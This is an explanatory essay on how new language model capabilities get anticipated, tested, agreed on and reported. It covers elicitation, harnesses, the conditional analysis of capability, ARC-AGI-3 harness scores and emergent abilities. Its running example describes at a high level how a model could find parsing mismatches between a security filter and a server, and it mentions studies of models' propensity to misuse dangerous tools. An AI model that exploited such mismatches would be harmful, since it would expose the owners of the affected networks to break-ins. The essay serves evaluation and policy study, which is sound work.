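# Anticipating, Recognising and Agreeing on New Language Model Capabilities Before They Are Reported

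## The steps between a new capability and a report of it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, and they find out much of what it can do only afterwards. In this field, a capability is something a model can do reliably under some suitable conditions, whether or not it does it by default. Some capabilities matter a great deal to people outside the company that trained the model. For instance, a model that can discover unknown security flaws in software is useful both to people defending the software and to people trying to break into it. Researchers have therefore proposed, and some governments have enacted, rules meant to inform the authorities of such capabilities early. Before a capability can be reported, someone must look for it, find it and persuade others that the model has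 it.

### How developers train a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a vast body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that did come next, the loss at that point is −ln p, which is 0 for p = 1, about 0.69 for p = 1/2 and about 4.6 for p = 1/100. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over a long stretch of text.

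A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change each number so that the loss would have been slightly lower. The training program makes these changes and repeats the process many times. CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University) explains that after training the parameters still look like billions or trillions of random numbers, but together they may enable the model to write stories or computer programs.

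Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the largest training runs up to 2025 probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This takes more compute when the model is used and helps most with hard problems in mathematics, code and science, so what a model can do depends partly on how much computing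 its user will pay for.

Nobody writes a list of abilities into the model at any stage. To take CSET's examples, a trained model has learned that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object, though nobody entered either rule or fact. CSET describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". This can be overstated, because developers choose the data and the rewards, and a company that rewards working code expects the model to get better at programming. But training also affects abilities well beyond those the developers were aiming to improve. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is Anthropic's own account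 of its training, and outsiders are poorly placed to check it.

### How evaluators test a model

Evaluators usually measure a capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a problem with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The number of trials matters because a model's output varies from run to run. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times out of three only 42% of the time (0.75³), but it will succeed at least once in three attempts 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Evaluators use the first kind of figure when consistency matters and the second when one success is enough.

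Asking a bare model a question and marking its answer can badly understate what the model can do. Elicitation means getting the model's best performance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, including more computing time per answer, added tools, further training and better prompts. Some of these take almost no effort. CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks without further training.

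A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, it can let a model run a program, read the error message and try again. Anthropic calls this the agent harness, or scaffold, and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate system that runs the tests and adds up the results. Its engineers also point out that evaluating an agent (a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps) means evaluating the model and the harness together. A score therefore depends on the model, harness, prompt, number of attempts and grader. A high score is good evidence that this combination can do the task, provided the model had not simply memorised the answers, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it, since it might have succeeded in a better setup.

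### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what harm follows

Suppose, as a running example, that a company has trained a model that is good at finding differences in how a security filter and a server read the same message. Many networks place such a filter in front of a server to block dangerous messages, and the server acts on whatever gets through. If the two programs read a message slightly differently, an attacker can write one that the filter passes as harmless but the server treats as a command.

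A model's ability to find security flaws in software is a capability. Researchers call its tendency to look for them unasked, or to refuse when a user asks, a propensity. Whether anyone suffers a break-in also depends on who has access to the model, how quickly the owners repair their software, and whether attackers already had easier ways in.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper whose contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, separated tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of a model's propensity to use them for harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examined what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safe conduct under pressure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) faults many existing tests of propensity for mixing it up with capability or with refusal. If the invented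 model's developer has trained it to refuse anything that resembles hacking, it will score zero on a test of mismatches, just as it would if it lacked the ability. Incidents are a poor guide too, because although one break-in by the model would prove that it is capable of one, a year without any would be little evidence that it isn't.

Harm is even harder to infer from a test score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which software developers believed that AI was making them more productive, although it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. It can even be unclear whether a capability will help or harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, observes that the ability to find unknown flaws in critical infrastructure also lets defenders patch them. Regulators have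 reason to ask about all of this, though each question needs different evidence. The EU code, as CSET describes it, requires developers to consider propensities as well as capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

Four things have to happen before a person or body able to act learns of a new capability. Someone has to anticipate it early enough to prepare a test, someone has to recognise it in a particular model, other competent people have to agree that it is there, and someone has to report it. The order is not rigid, since users sometimes discover an ability that nobody had foreseen, but accidental discoveries tend to come late.

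In the invented company, the trouble may start with missing tests. All its security tests give the model one program and ask it to find the flaw. A mismatch between two programs is not a flaw in either one alone, so none of these tests can reveal the skill. The scores look ordinary and the company releases the model. According to CSET, nobody can predict capabilities that they did not think to measure. Thinking of the right capability would still not tell the company when to expect it, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific capability will appear, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

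Suppose an engineer did think of mismatches. She collects forty pairs of programs with known mismatches and gives the model the source code. But finding a mismatch in practice means sending hundreds of odd messages to both programs and comparing what they do, and her test has no harness for running them. The model scores zero out of forty. Anthropic's engineers warn that when a leading model scores zero over many trials, the task is most often broken. They cite an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, that found a model could fail because the grader looked for a file in a location the instructions didn't specify. The engineer ought to check her test, but she has a release date to meet, and a model without the skill would also have scored zero.

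Tests can also fail to show progress when a model scores near the maximum. Carlini and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview did so well on most of their benchmarks that these could no longer show how far it had advanced, so they turned to searching for unknown flaws in real software. Better tests take time to build. According to CSET, almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had designed and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks.

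Two teams can run the same good test and still disagree about whether a model has a capability. Suppose both use the same forty pairs and a proper harness, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given mismatch on each attempt. The company's own team allows one attempt per pair, finds 4 of the 40 mismatches, and writes that the model cannot do this reliably. An outside team allows twenty attempts per pair, which raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. It finds 35 of the 40 and writes that the model can. Neither team has made a mistake, and both would get much the same numbers if they repeated the work. They disagree about whether twenty attempts should count, which depends on how many attempts an attacker could realistically make.

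A similar dispute took place after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some of them pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. People can accept all of those scores and still disagree about how large the advance was.

Finally, suppose both teams agree that the model can find mismatches. The company fears that anything it sends to the government will leak and expose its trade secrets. The outside team has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody is sure which office would take such a report. So nobody sends the memo, and the owners of the filters and servers learn about the problem when somebody else's model finds it. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, described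 all three obstacles in the United States.

All four failures look the same from outside because no report arrives. An official who receives nothing cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability, the test was bad, the evaluators are still arguing or the company has kept quiet.

### Why a duty to report depends on the earlier steps

The example suggests a general argument about any rule that obliges a developer to report some capability X.

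1. The developer and the body that receives the report need a shared description of X, close enough that they would sort most cases the same way. Otherwise the developer cannot know what it owes.
2. Nobody can read off from a model's design or training whether it fits the description. The developer therefore needs a test for X.
3. A test yields scores and records of what the model did. Someone has to judge whether these amount to X, and the parties have to accept that verdict, or at least accept who gives it.
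4. So a duty to report X can work as intended only where there is a shared description of X, a test for it and an accepted verdict.

There is evidence that all three were scarce. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) said independently that current definitions were too vague. The paper warns that vague definitions can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to hold back for fear that a report will fall outside legal protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities exists. Interviewees for the 2024 paper also said that a test written for one company's model sometimes cannot easily be used on another's. The paper found no clear way to reach a verdict when a company and its contracted evaluators disagreed about how serious a finding was.

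The same paper calls the lack of robust evaluation a gap, but says in a footnote that it does not try to close it and assumes that evaluation techniques exist and will improve. In its worked example, a developer's model makes a leap in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure, and the developer "identifies this during evaluation". A government agency verifies the result and is alarmed by it. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws, and when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have minimal effect. The example covers anticipation and recognition in one sentence, and agreement follows at once. That is reasonable for a paper about passing information on, but the good outcome depends on those steps succeeding, which the paper assumes.

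The argument covers only duties to report a named capability. A law can instead require a developer to report every training run above a certain amount of compute. This requires no test of what the model can do, but the recipient of the report has to guess its capabilities.

A developer can report raw evidence and let others judge it, which is a reason not to require an accepted verdict before reporting. The two teams with the forty pairs of programs could each have sent in their scores, their records and the number of attempts they allowed without first settling what "can" means. The other two conditions are harder to avoid, because someone must still decide which evidence is worth sending, and a test that nobody thought of produces no evidence. Later sections examine how far reporting without a verdict can go.

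## What it means to say that a model has a capability

The two teams with the forty pairs of programs agreed on their numbers but disagreed about what "can" means. Philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century about what it takes for a person to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt that work to language models. Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The hard part is saying what "reliably" and "tried" could mean for a computer program.

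### From a claim to a test

They consider claims of the form "M is able to do X", where M is a model and X a capability. They use "able" to mean a general ability, as in "Jian can hit a home run", not the chance that Jian will hit one on the next pitch.

To test such a claim, an evaluator first chooses an operationalisation, which consists of tasks that stand for the capability and a success condition for each. Harding and Sharadin call each task a query. If X is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs the sum.

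A prompting strategy turns a query into an input that the model can process. One strategy turns (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?", and another might put some solved examples before the question. The prompting strategy is one of the test's background conditions, along with the harness, the computing time allowed, and the rule the software uses to pick each token from the model's probabilities.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of checking it. Evaluators can ask whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the capability (content validity) and whether they resemble the settings in which people will use the model (ecological validity). They can also check that the scores agree more closely with other tests of the same capability than with tests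 of something else. An example of low validity is using an exam meant to be taken without calculators to measure arithmetic in general. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to work with, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for that paper. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024. Even so, it is good evidence that a benchmark's name is a weak guide to what it measures.

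Harding and Sharadin conclude that no benchmark can serve as the definition of a capability. A benchmark sets one way to measure a capability, but what people mean by that capability varies with the setting. Many capabilities have no benchmark and may never get a good one, including some that matter most for early warning. Few people know how to write test questions for scientific discoveries that nobody has made, and building a model to test whether it can design a new pathogen would itself be dangerous.

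### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any account of capability. One is that more reliable success should count as stronger evidence of capability. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. This program has some chance of giving any answer that a real model gives. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of one particular twenty-token answer is about 1 in 10<sup>94</sup>. Nobody would say that this chance means the program can answer the question.

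We also need to separate competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can be present without the other. A student can perform well by cheating, without being competent, or can know the material but panic and perform badly.

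Hu and Frank tested whether language models were sensitive to the grammatical difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They asked some models which sentence was better, and they also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, which suggests that having to answer a question about grammar added a difficulty unrelated to the grammatical skill itself.

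*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and proposes that a model's competence is most naturally measured by its probabilities, and its performance by its answers to prompts. This works for grammar, where the evaluator knows which two sentences to compare, but it is much less clear which probabilities would show that a model can break into a server.

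A distinction made for people may also not apply to models. In people, many failures have temporary causes that an experimenter can remove. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks the closer parallel in a model is a conflict between circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. Researchers have seen something like this in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A network had formed a general method for the sums, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its output until further training removed them. A purely behavioural test during that period would have understated what the network had learned.

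The remaining requirement is non-coincidence: accidental successes should not count. To see why it is needed, consider what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most people in machine learning use:

*M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which M reliably does X.*

The orthodox analysis handles the panicking student well, since failing in one setting doesn't rule out succeeding in another. But it also counts models as having capabilities they lack. Suppose an evaluator tests addition with a prompting strategy that writes the correct answer into each prompt. For (23, 34) the prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", for (41, 12) it tells the model to output 53, and so on. A model that can only copy will get every sum right, because the evaluator has already done the adding. On the orthodox analysis this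 model can add, because it reliably gives correct sums under some set of background conditions.

### The conditional analysis and its test

Harding and Sharadin repair this by adding a condition:

*M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if being directed at X is the best explanation of M's output, then M succeeds at X.*

In this account, "trying" is shorthand for the clause about explanation, and a model doesn't need to have intentions. Repeating the number in the prompt explains the copying model's outputs better than addition does, so those outputs don't count as attempts to add, and the correct ones are no evidence that the model can add.

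To find out which explanation is best, an evaluator changes the input and watches the output. Under this behavioural test, an output is directed at X if it changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't.

If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, because the sum changes. It should still answer 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", because the sum stays the same. A model that does both counts as trying to add.

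If "Whatever I ask, output 57" comes before the question, the model still outputs 57 when 24 replaces 23, and so fails the test. In another of their examples, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to output 57. The answer will probably change when the sum does, as it should, but it will probably also change when the evaluator replaces the + sign with "plus", which should make no difference. One rewording isn't quite enough, because a model choosing evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 would repeat 57 about 9% of the time. With two rewordings, it would repeat 57 both times less than 1% of the time.

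The changes that matter in this test are those that alter the right answer. Replacing (23, 34) with (22, 35) changes the query, but a model that adds correctly should still answer 57. A model that always multiplies would also pass both halves of the test as described above, since its answer goes from 782 to 816 when 23 becomes 24 and is unaffected by rewording. The pair (22, 35) exposes it, because the sum stays at 57 while the product falls to 770. Harding and Sharadin recognise that the evaluator has to find changes for which the rival explanations predict different answers. This is possible only if someone has already thought of those explanations.

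The same method works on the mismatches between filters and servers. Each of the engineer's forty pairs contains a known mismatch, so a model that habitually attributes mismatches to the way programs read message headers may be right about many of them without comparing the programs. She could rename the variables in the code, which should not change the answer, and then repair one of the programs so that the mismatch disappears. If the model still reports the mismatch after the repair, it was not detecting it by comparing the programs.

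### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Harding and Sharadin give two real cases of success by coincidence. One is BERT, an early language model that scored highly on the standard benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a set of statements entails a conclusion. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that simple rules about the form of the sentences could largely explain these scores. One rule was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the statements. This rule often works, but it would accept "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". BERT did worse on examples that the researchers built so that the rules would give wrong answers.

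The other case is memorisation. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset for testing whether a system can tell which of two things causes the other. Evaluators typically test for memorisation by giving a model part of an entry and seeing whether it can complete the rest. They have to rely on such tests because companies often keep their training data secret.

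The two cases support different conclusions. McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT failed once the shortcut stopped working, which is evidence that it lacked the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. The memorised pairs show only that this dataset cannot be used to determine whether GPT-4 was good at working out causes. It might have been, and testing that would require new pairs.

The problem has not gone away with better models. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which models trace faults to their causes, found that between 15% and 23% of each model's correct answers lacked support in the evidence. This rate did not rise steadily with the models' ability, but more capable models still produced more unsupported correct answers in total because they produced more correct answers overall.

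### Where the account comes under strain

Many philosophers want to know whether a model understands language or is merely sensitive to which words tend to occur together. Harding and Sharadin accept that if the two would lead to the same output in every possible setting, no change of input can tell them apart. They suggest looking at the model's internal computations instead. The distinction matters less to anyone worried about break-ins, since two capabilities that never differ in behaviour would do the same damage. The practical danger is a difference that affects behaviour only in conditions that nobody tested.

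They also concede that for some tasks, such as translation, every change of input is relevant. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so the evaluator seems unable to alter anything and still expect the same output. This may be too pessimistic for translation, because the evaluator can still reword the instruction around the sentence. But that would only show whether the model understood the instruction, not whether it had memorised the translation.

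Their scoring procedure raises a more serious difficulty. They tell evaluators to discard the outputs where the model did not try and to measure reliability on the rest. Suppose a model gives up on thirty of the forty pairs of programs and finds the mismatch in nine of the other ten. Its success rate is 90% if giving up counts as not trying, and 22.5% if it counts as failing. The model may also have attempted only the easy pairs. An evaluator who could sort the outputs after seeing them could get nearly any result, so Harding and Sharadin require evaluators to register their test for trying beforehand. They also tell evaluators to be wary of claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries.

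The extreme case is a model that never tries. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually leaves the underlying ability in place but makes it harder to bring out. If such training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to produce hate speech, and it seems natural to say that the model would have lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value. They offer an amendment, borrowed from work on human ability, which requires that the model have a practically available action that would typically lead to X if attempted. For a language model, they measure how available an action is by the probability of the corresponding outputs.

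The threshold for reliability also has to depend on the capability. For harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech, Harding and Sharadin observe, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation. An attacker who can easily check whether an attack worked can also turn an unreliable model into a reliable method by running it again, as the outside team did with its twenty attempts. In the terms of the conditional analysis, the two teams disagree about the background conditions and the threshold for "reliably", and the analysis provides no way to choose between their positions.

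### Capability over a domain, and capability inside the model

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found no agreed definition of capability in the field and set out some candidates. One limits each claim to a stated set of inputs, A. If f is the model and g is a function that does the task perfectly, the claim is that f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g, meaning that the model approximately matches g on every input in A. For example, "the model can add" becomes "the model matches addition on pairs of two-digit numbers". Anyone making the claim therefore has to say where the ability stops. An evaluator can test only a sample of a large set, so the claim also needs an argument that the model would perform similarly on the untested inputs.

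On this view it doesn't matter how the model gets its answers. A model that had memorised the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would have the capability over that domain. Millière and Rathkopf would deny that it was competent at addition, because a lookup table doesn't help with new cases. If the model will only ever be given sums it has memorised, Harding and Sharadin would say it has an ability specific to that setting, but not a general ability to add. The difference is unimportant to a buyer who needs two-digit sums, but it matters a great deal to an official who wants to know whether a model that found forty known security flaws will find another.

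The domain view has more trouble with refusals, because a model trained to refuse requests for attacks does not match the function that writes them and so appears to lack the capability. Anwar and colleagues describe another conception that avoids this problem by identifying a capability with a computation inside the model. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit that performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active. Finding such circuits could give warning of what a model might do after someone has retrained it to stop refusing, but the methods for finding them still have technical problems. Another proposal, borrowed from psychology, treats capabilities as the hidden factors that best explain differences in scores across many models, though these factors may not correspond to skills people would recognise.

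Anwar and colleagues also distinguish between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. Complete absence is the hardest to establish. On the conditional analysis, an evaluator would have to show that no set of conditions brings out the capability, and the possible prompts and harnesses are endless. Anwar and colleagues warn that trying prompts and training the model further cannot rigorously prove that a capability is absent.

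A model that partly has a capability may succeed only on some inputs, succeed only some of the time, or be able to do only some of the steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, isolates the last case by testing a model on a task under three conditions. The evaluator supplies nothing, correct answers to the earlier steps, or deliberately wrong answers to those steps. The engineer could do something similar by telling the model how each program reads a given message. If the model then spots the mismatch, it can compare the two readings but can't discover them on its own.

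### What "the model" is

So far we have used M without specifying what counts as part of the model. The core of a language model is the function that scores every possible next token. This function can't hold a conversation without software that cuts text into tokens and picks tokens from the scores, and companies usually add instructions, filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat the rest as background conditions. They call this choice largely conventional and, as a guide, say it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same across all evaluations of that model.

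GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test of the rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two sets of scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that earlier work is not lost.

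| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores measure how few actions the model takes on each level relative to a human baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games that Astra solved.

ARC Prize varied the harness, so under the rule the harness is a background condition and both columns describe one model. On the conditional analysis, Astra clearly has the capability, because under some conditions it plays these games almost perfectly by this measure. The 62.7% reflects a limit on performance. The higher score doesn't look like the copied sums, because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies no rules or solutions and only preserves what the model has already worked out.

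What the rule counts as part of the model depends on what the evaluators keep constant. If ARC Prize had run only the Standard harness, that harness would have been part of the model, and "Astra" would have named a system that scores 62.7%. Someone studying OpenAI's own products would draw the line in a different place. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and deploys them with the same features in ChatGPT. The features stay the same across evaluations of ChatGPT, so under the rule they are part of the model. The rule is usable once people have agreed on a set of evaluations, but it can't settle a disagreement between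 groups that keep different things constant.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But the 62.7% score also came from an assembled system. Astra has no score without a harness, because it could not make a move without one.

A related problem is which conditions to use when comparing models. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies, since every model meets the same conditions. Harding and Sharadin recommend giving each model the conditions in which it does best, because the same conditions may hold one model back more than another. The Standard harness shows how well models perform with a common interface, while the recommended method would show how capable each model is. TNW points out that a widely repeated comparison followed neither approach,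 since it set Astra's 99.9% on the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

Anwar and colleagues ask whether credit could be divided between a model and the software around it, and mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together. Each member's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the members could join. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% without the adapter's features and 98.6% with them, and the features score nothing without a model. Astra's share is then (62.7 + 98.6)/2, or about 80.7 points, and the features get the other 17.9. These shares depend on how much of the software is counted together with the model. With no harness at all, Astra scores zero, so the model and the harness would get 49.3 points each.

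The boundary is hardest to draw when the model learns something from the surrounding material. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add and learns to multiply from a prompt explaining, with worked examples, how to multiply using addition. It is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or creates one. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, even though the model wrote many of the tools.

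### What a person can do with the model

Claims about a model are easy to confuse with claims about its users. Harding and Sharadin point out that "inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using M" could be true even if M cannot create malware. In the invented company, the model had no harness for sending messages to the two programs, but an engineer could send them, report the results to the model and ask it what to try next. The engineer and the model might find mismatches that neither would have found alone.

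A model can also have a general ability that it lacks in a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. Customers could not use the model to do harm, but somebody who obtained its weights and ran them without the filter could. Real filters are imperfect, so how much of the ability most customers can use depends on their skill and persistence.

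Testing a claim about users therefore requires human participants, and researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. A model might answer every question about a dangerous procedure correctly but provide little uplift, because its users could have found the answers elsewhere or fail at the laboratory work. A reporting rule has to specify which kind of claim it covers. A rule that covers only what a model can do by itself would not require the company in the example to report the engineer's discoveries, while a rule that covers only what customers can do would let the company stay silent about an ability that its filter blocks.

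## When a capability counts as emergent

Anyone who hopes to have a test ready in time needs to know whether new capabilities appear with any warning. Much of the debate has been about whether language model capabilities are "emergent", a word researchers use in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of one word

People may call a capability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, because small models lack it and large ones have it, because it improves suddenly as models grow, or because it surprised them. These often go together, but each can occur without the others.

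TriviaQA is a benchmark of general-knowledge questions. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, had no special training for it, yet it beat models that had. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that performance on tasks like this improved smoothly and predictably as models grew. The ability did not appear suddenly, and smaller models already had it to some degree.

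Suppose a developer trains a series of models to recite a parts catalogue too long for a small model to store. Each larger model recites more of it, and only the largest recites it all. But the developer trained for this ability, saw steady progress and could have estimated the model size required.

A capability can also appear suddenly without being unexpected or new. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately produced a sudden jump in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with network size. When they gave credit only for classifying a whole set of digits correctly, the same networks appeared to acquire an ability abruptly. The researchers had trained for the task and expected the jump, and the smaller networks already had the skill to a lesser degree.

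A capability can be surprising even when the model is small and its developers were aiming for that capability. Early research found that training models to follow written instructions helped only those with about 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to follow instructions, and human judges rated it above much larger models. This would have surprised anyone who had relied on the earlier result.

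A reporting rule that used the word "emergent" without defining it could leave large gaps. If the invented company had deliberately trained its model to find mismatches between filters and servers, the skill would not be emergent in the sense of being untrained, but it would be just as useful to an attacker. From here on, an emergent capability is one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller models' scores. Whether it was predictable can depend on which scores somebody chose to record, and most of the dispute is about this.

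### The evidence of 2022

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that simply extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Their graphs showed scores close to chance up to some scale and well above it afterwards, though their definition doesn't mention suddenness. Later writers often make suddenness part of the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly", but notes that others contest this.

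The graphs used results from several companies' models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. The largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest, so these figures can't show how abruptly scores rose between them.

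Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a more instructive case for anticipating capabilities. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers reasonably suspected the architecture or training objective and suggested trying a different design. But greater scale was enough, as Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute, later scored above chance without those changes.

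An ability does not appear at a fixed model size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better. An official who watched only for models above 175 billion parameters would have missed this improvement. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain it.

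In the same paper, Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their graphs, that a test which accepts only an exact answer can hide gradual improvement. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers, and it improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they found that this neither explained the jumps nor let them predict when one would come.

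### How a choice of metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this caveat into a full explanation. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting the whole answer right is p<sup>L</sup>. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
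|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose a model has probability p of getting each token of a ten-token answer right, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises, but the chance of a perfect answer barely moves at first. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.02 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds almost nine.

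Scale affects the score through the loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so p = e<sup>−loss</sup> and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is e<sup>−L × loss</sup>. Halving the loss therefore raises that chance to its square root. If every tenfold increase in parameters halved the loss, successive models might score 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. The loss falls by the same factor each time, but on a graph with a linear axis the first two models seem unable to do the task at all.

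Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.50 gets about one in a thousand ten-token answers right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

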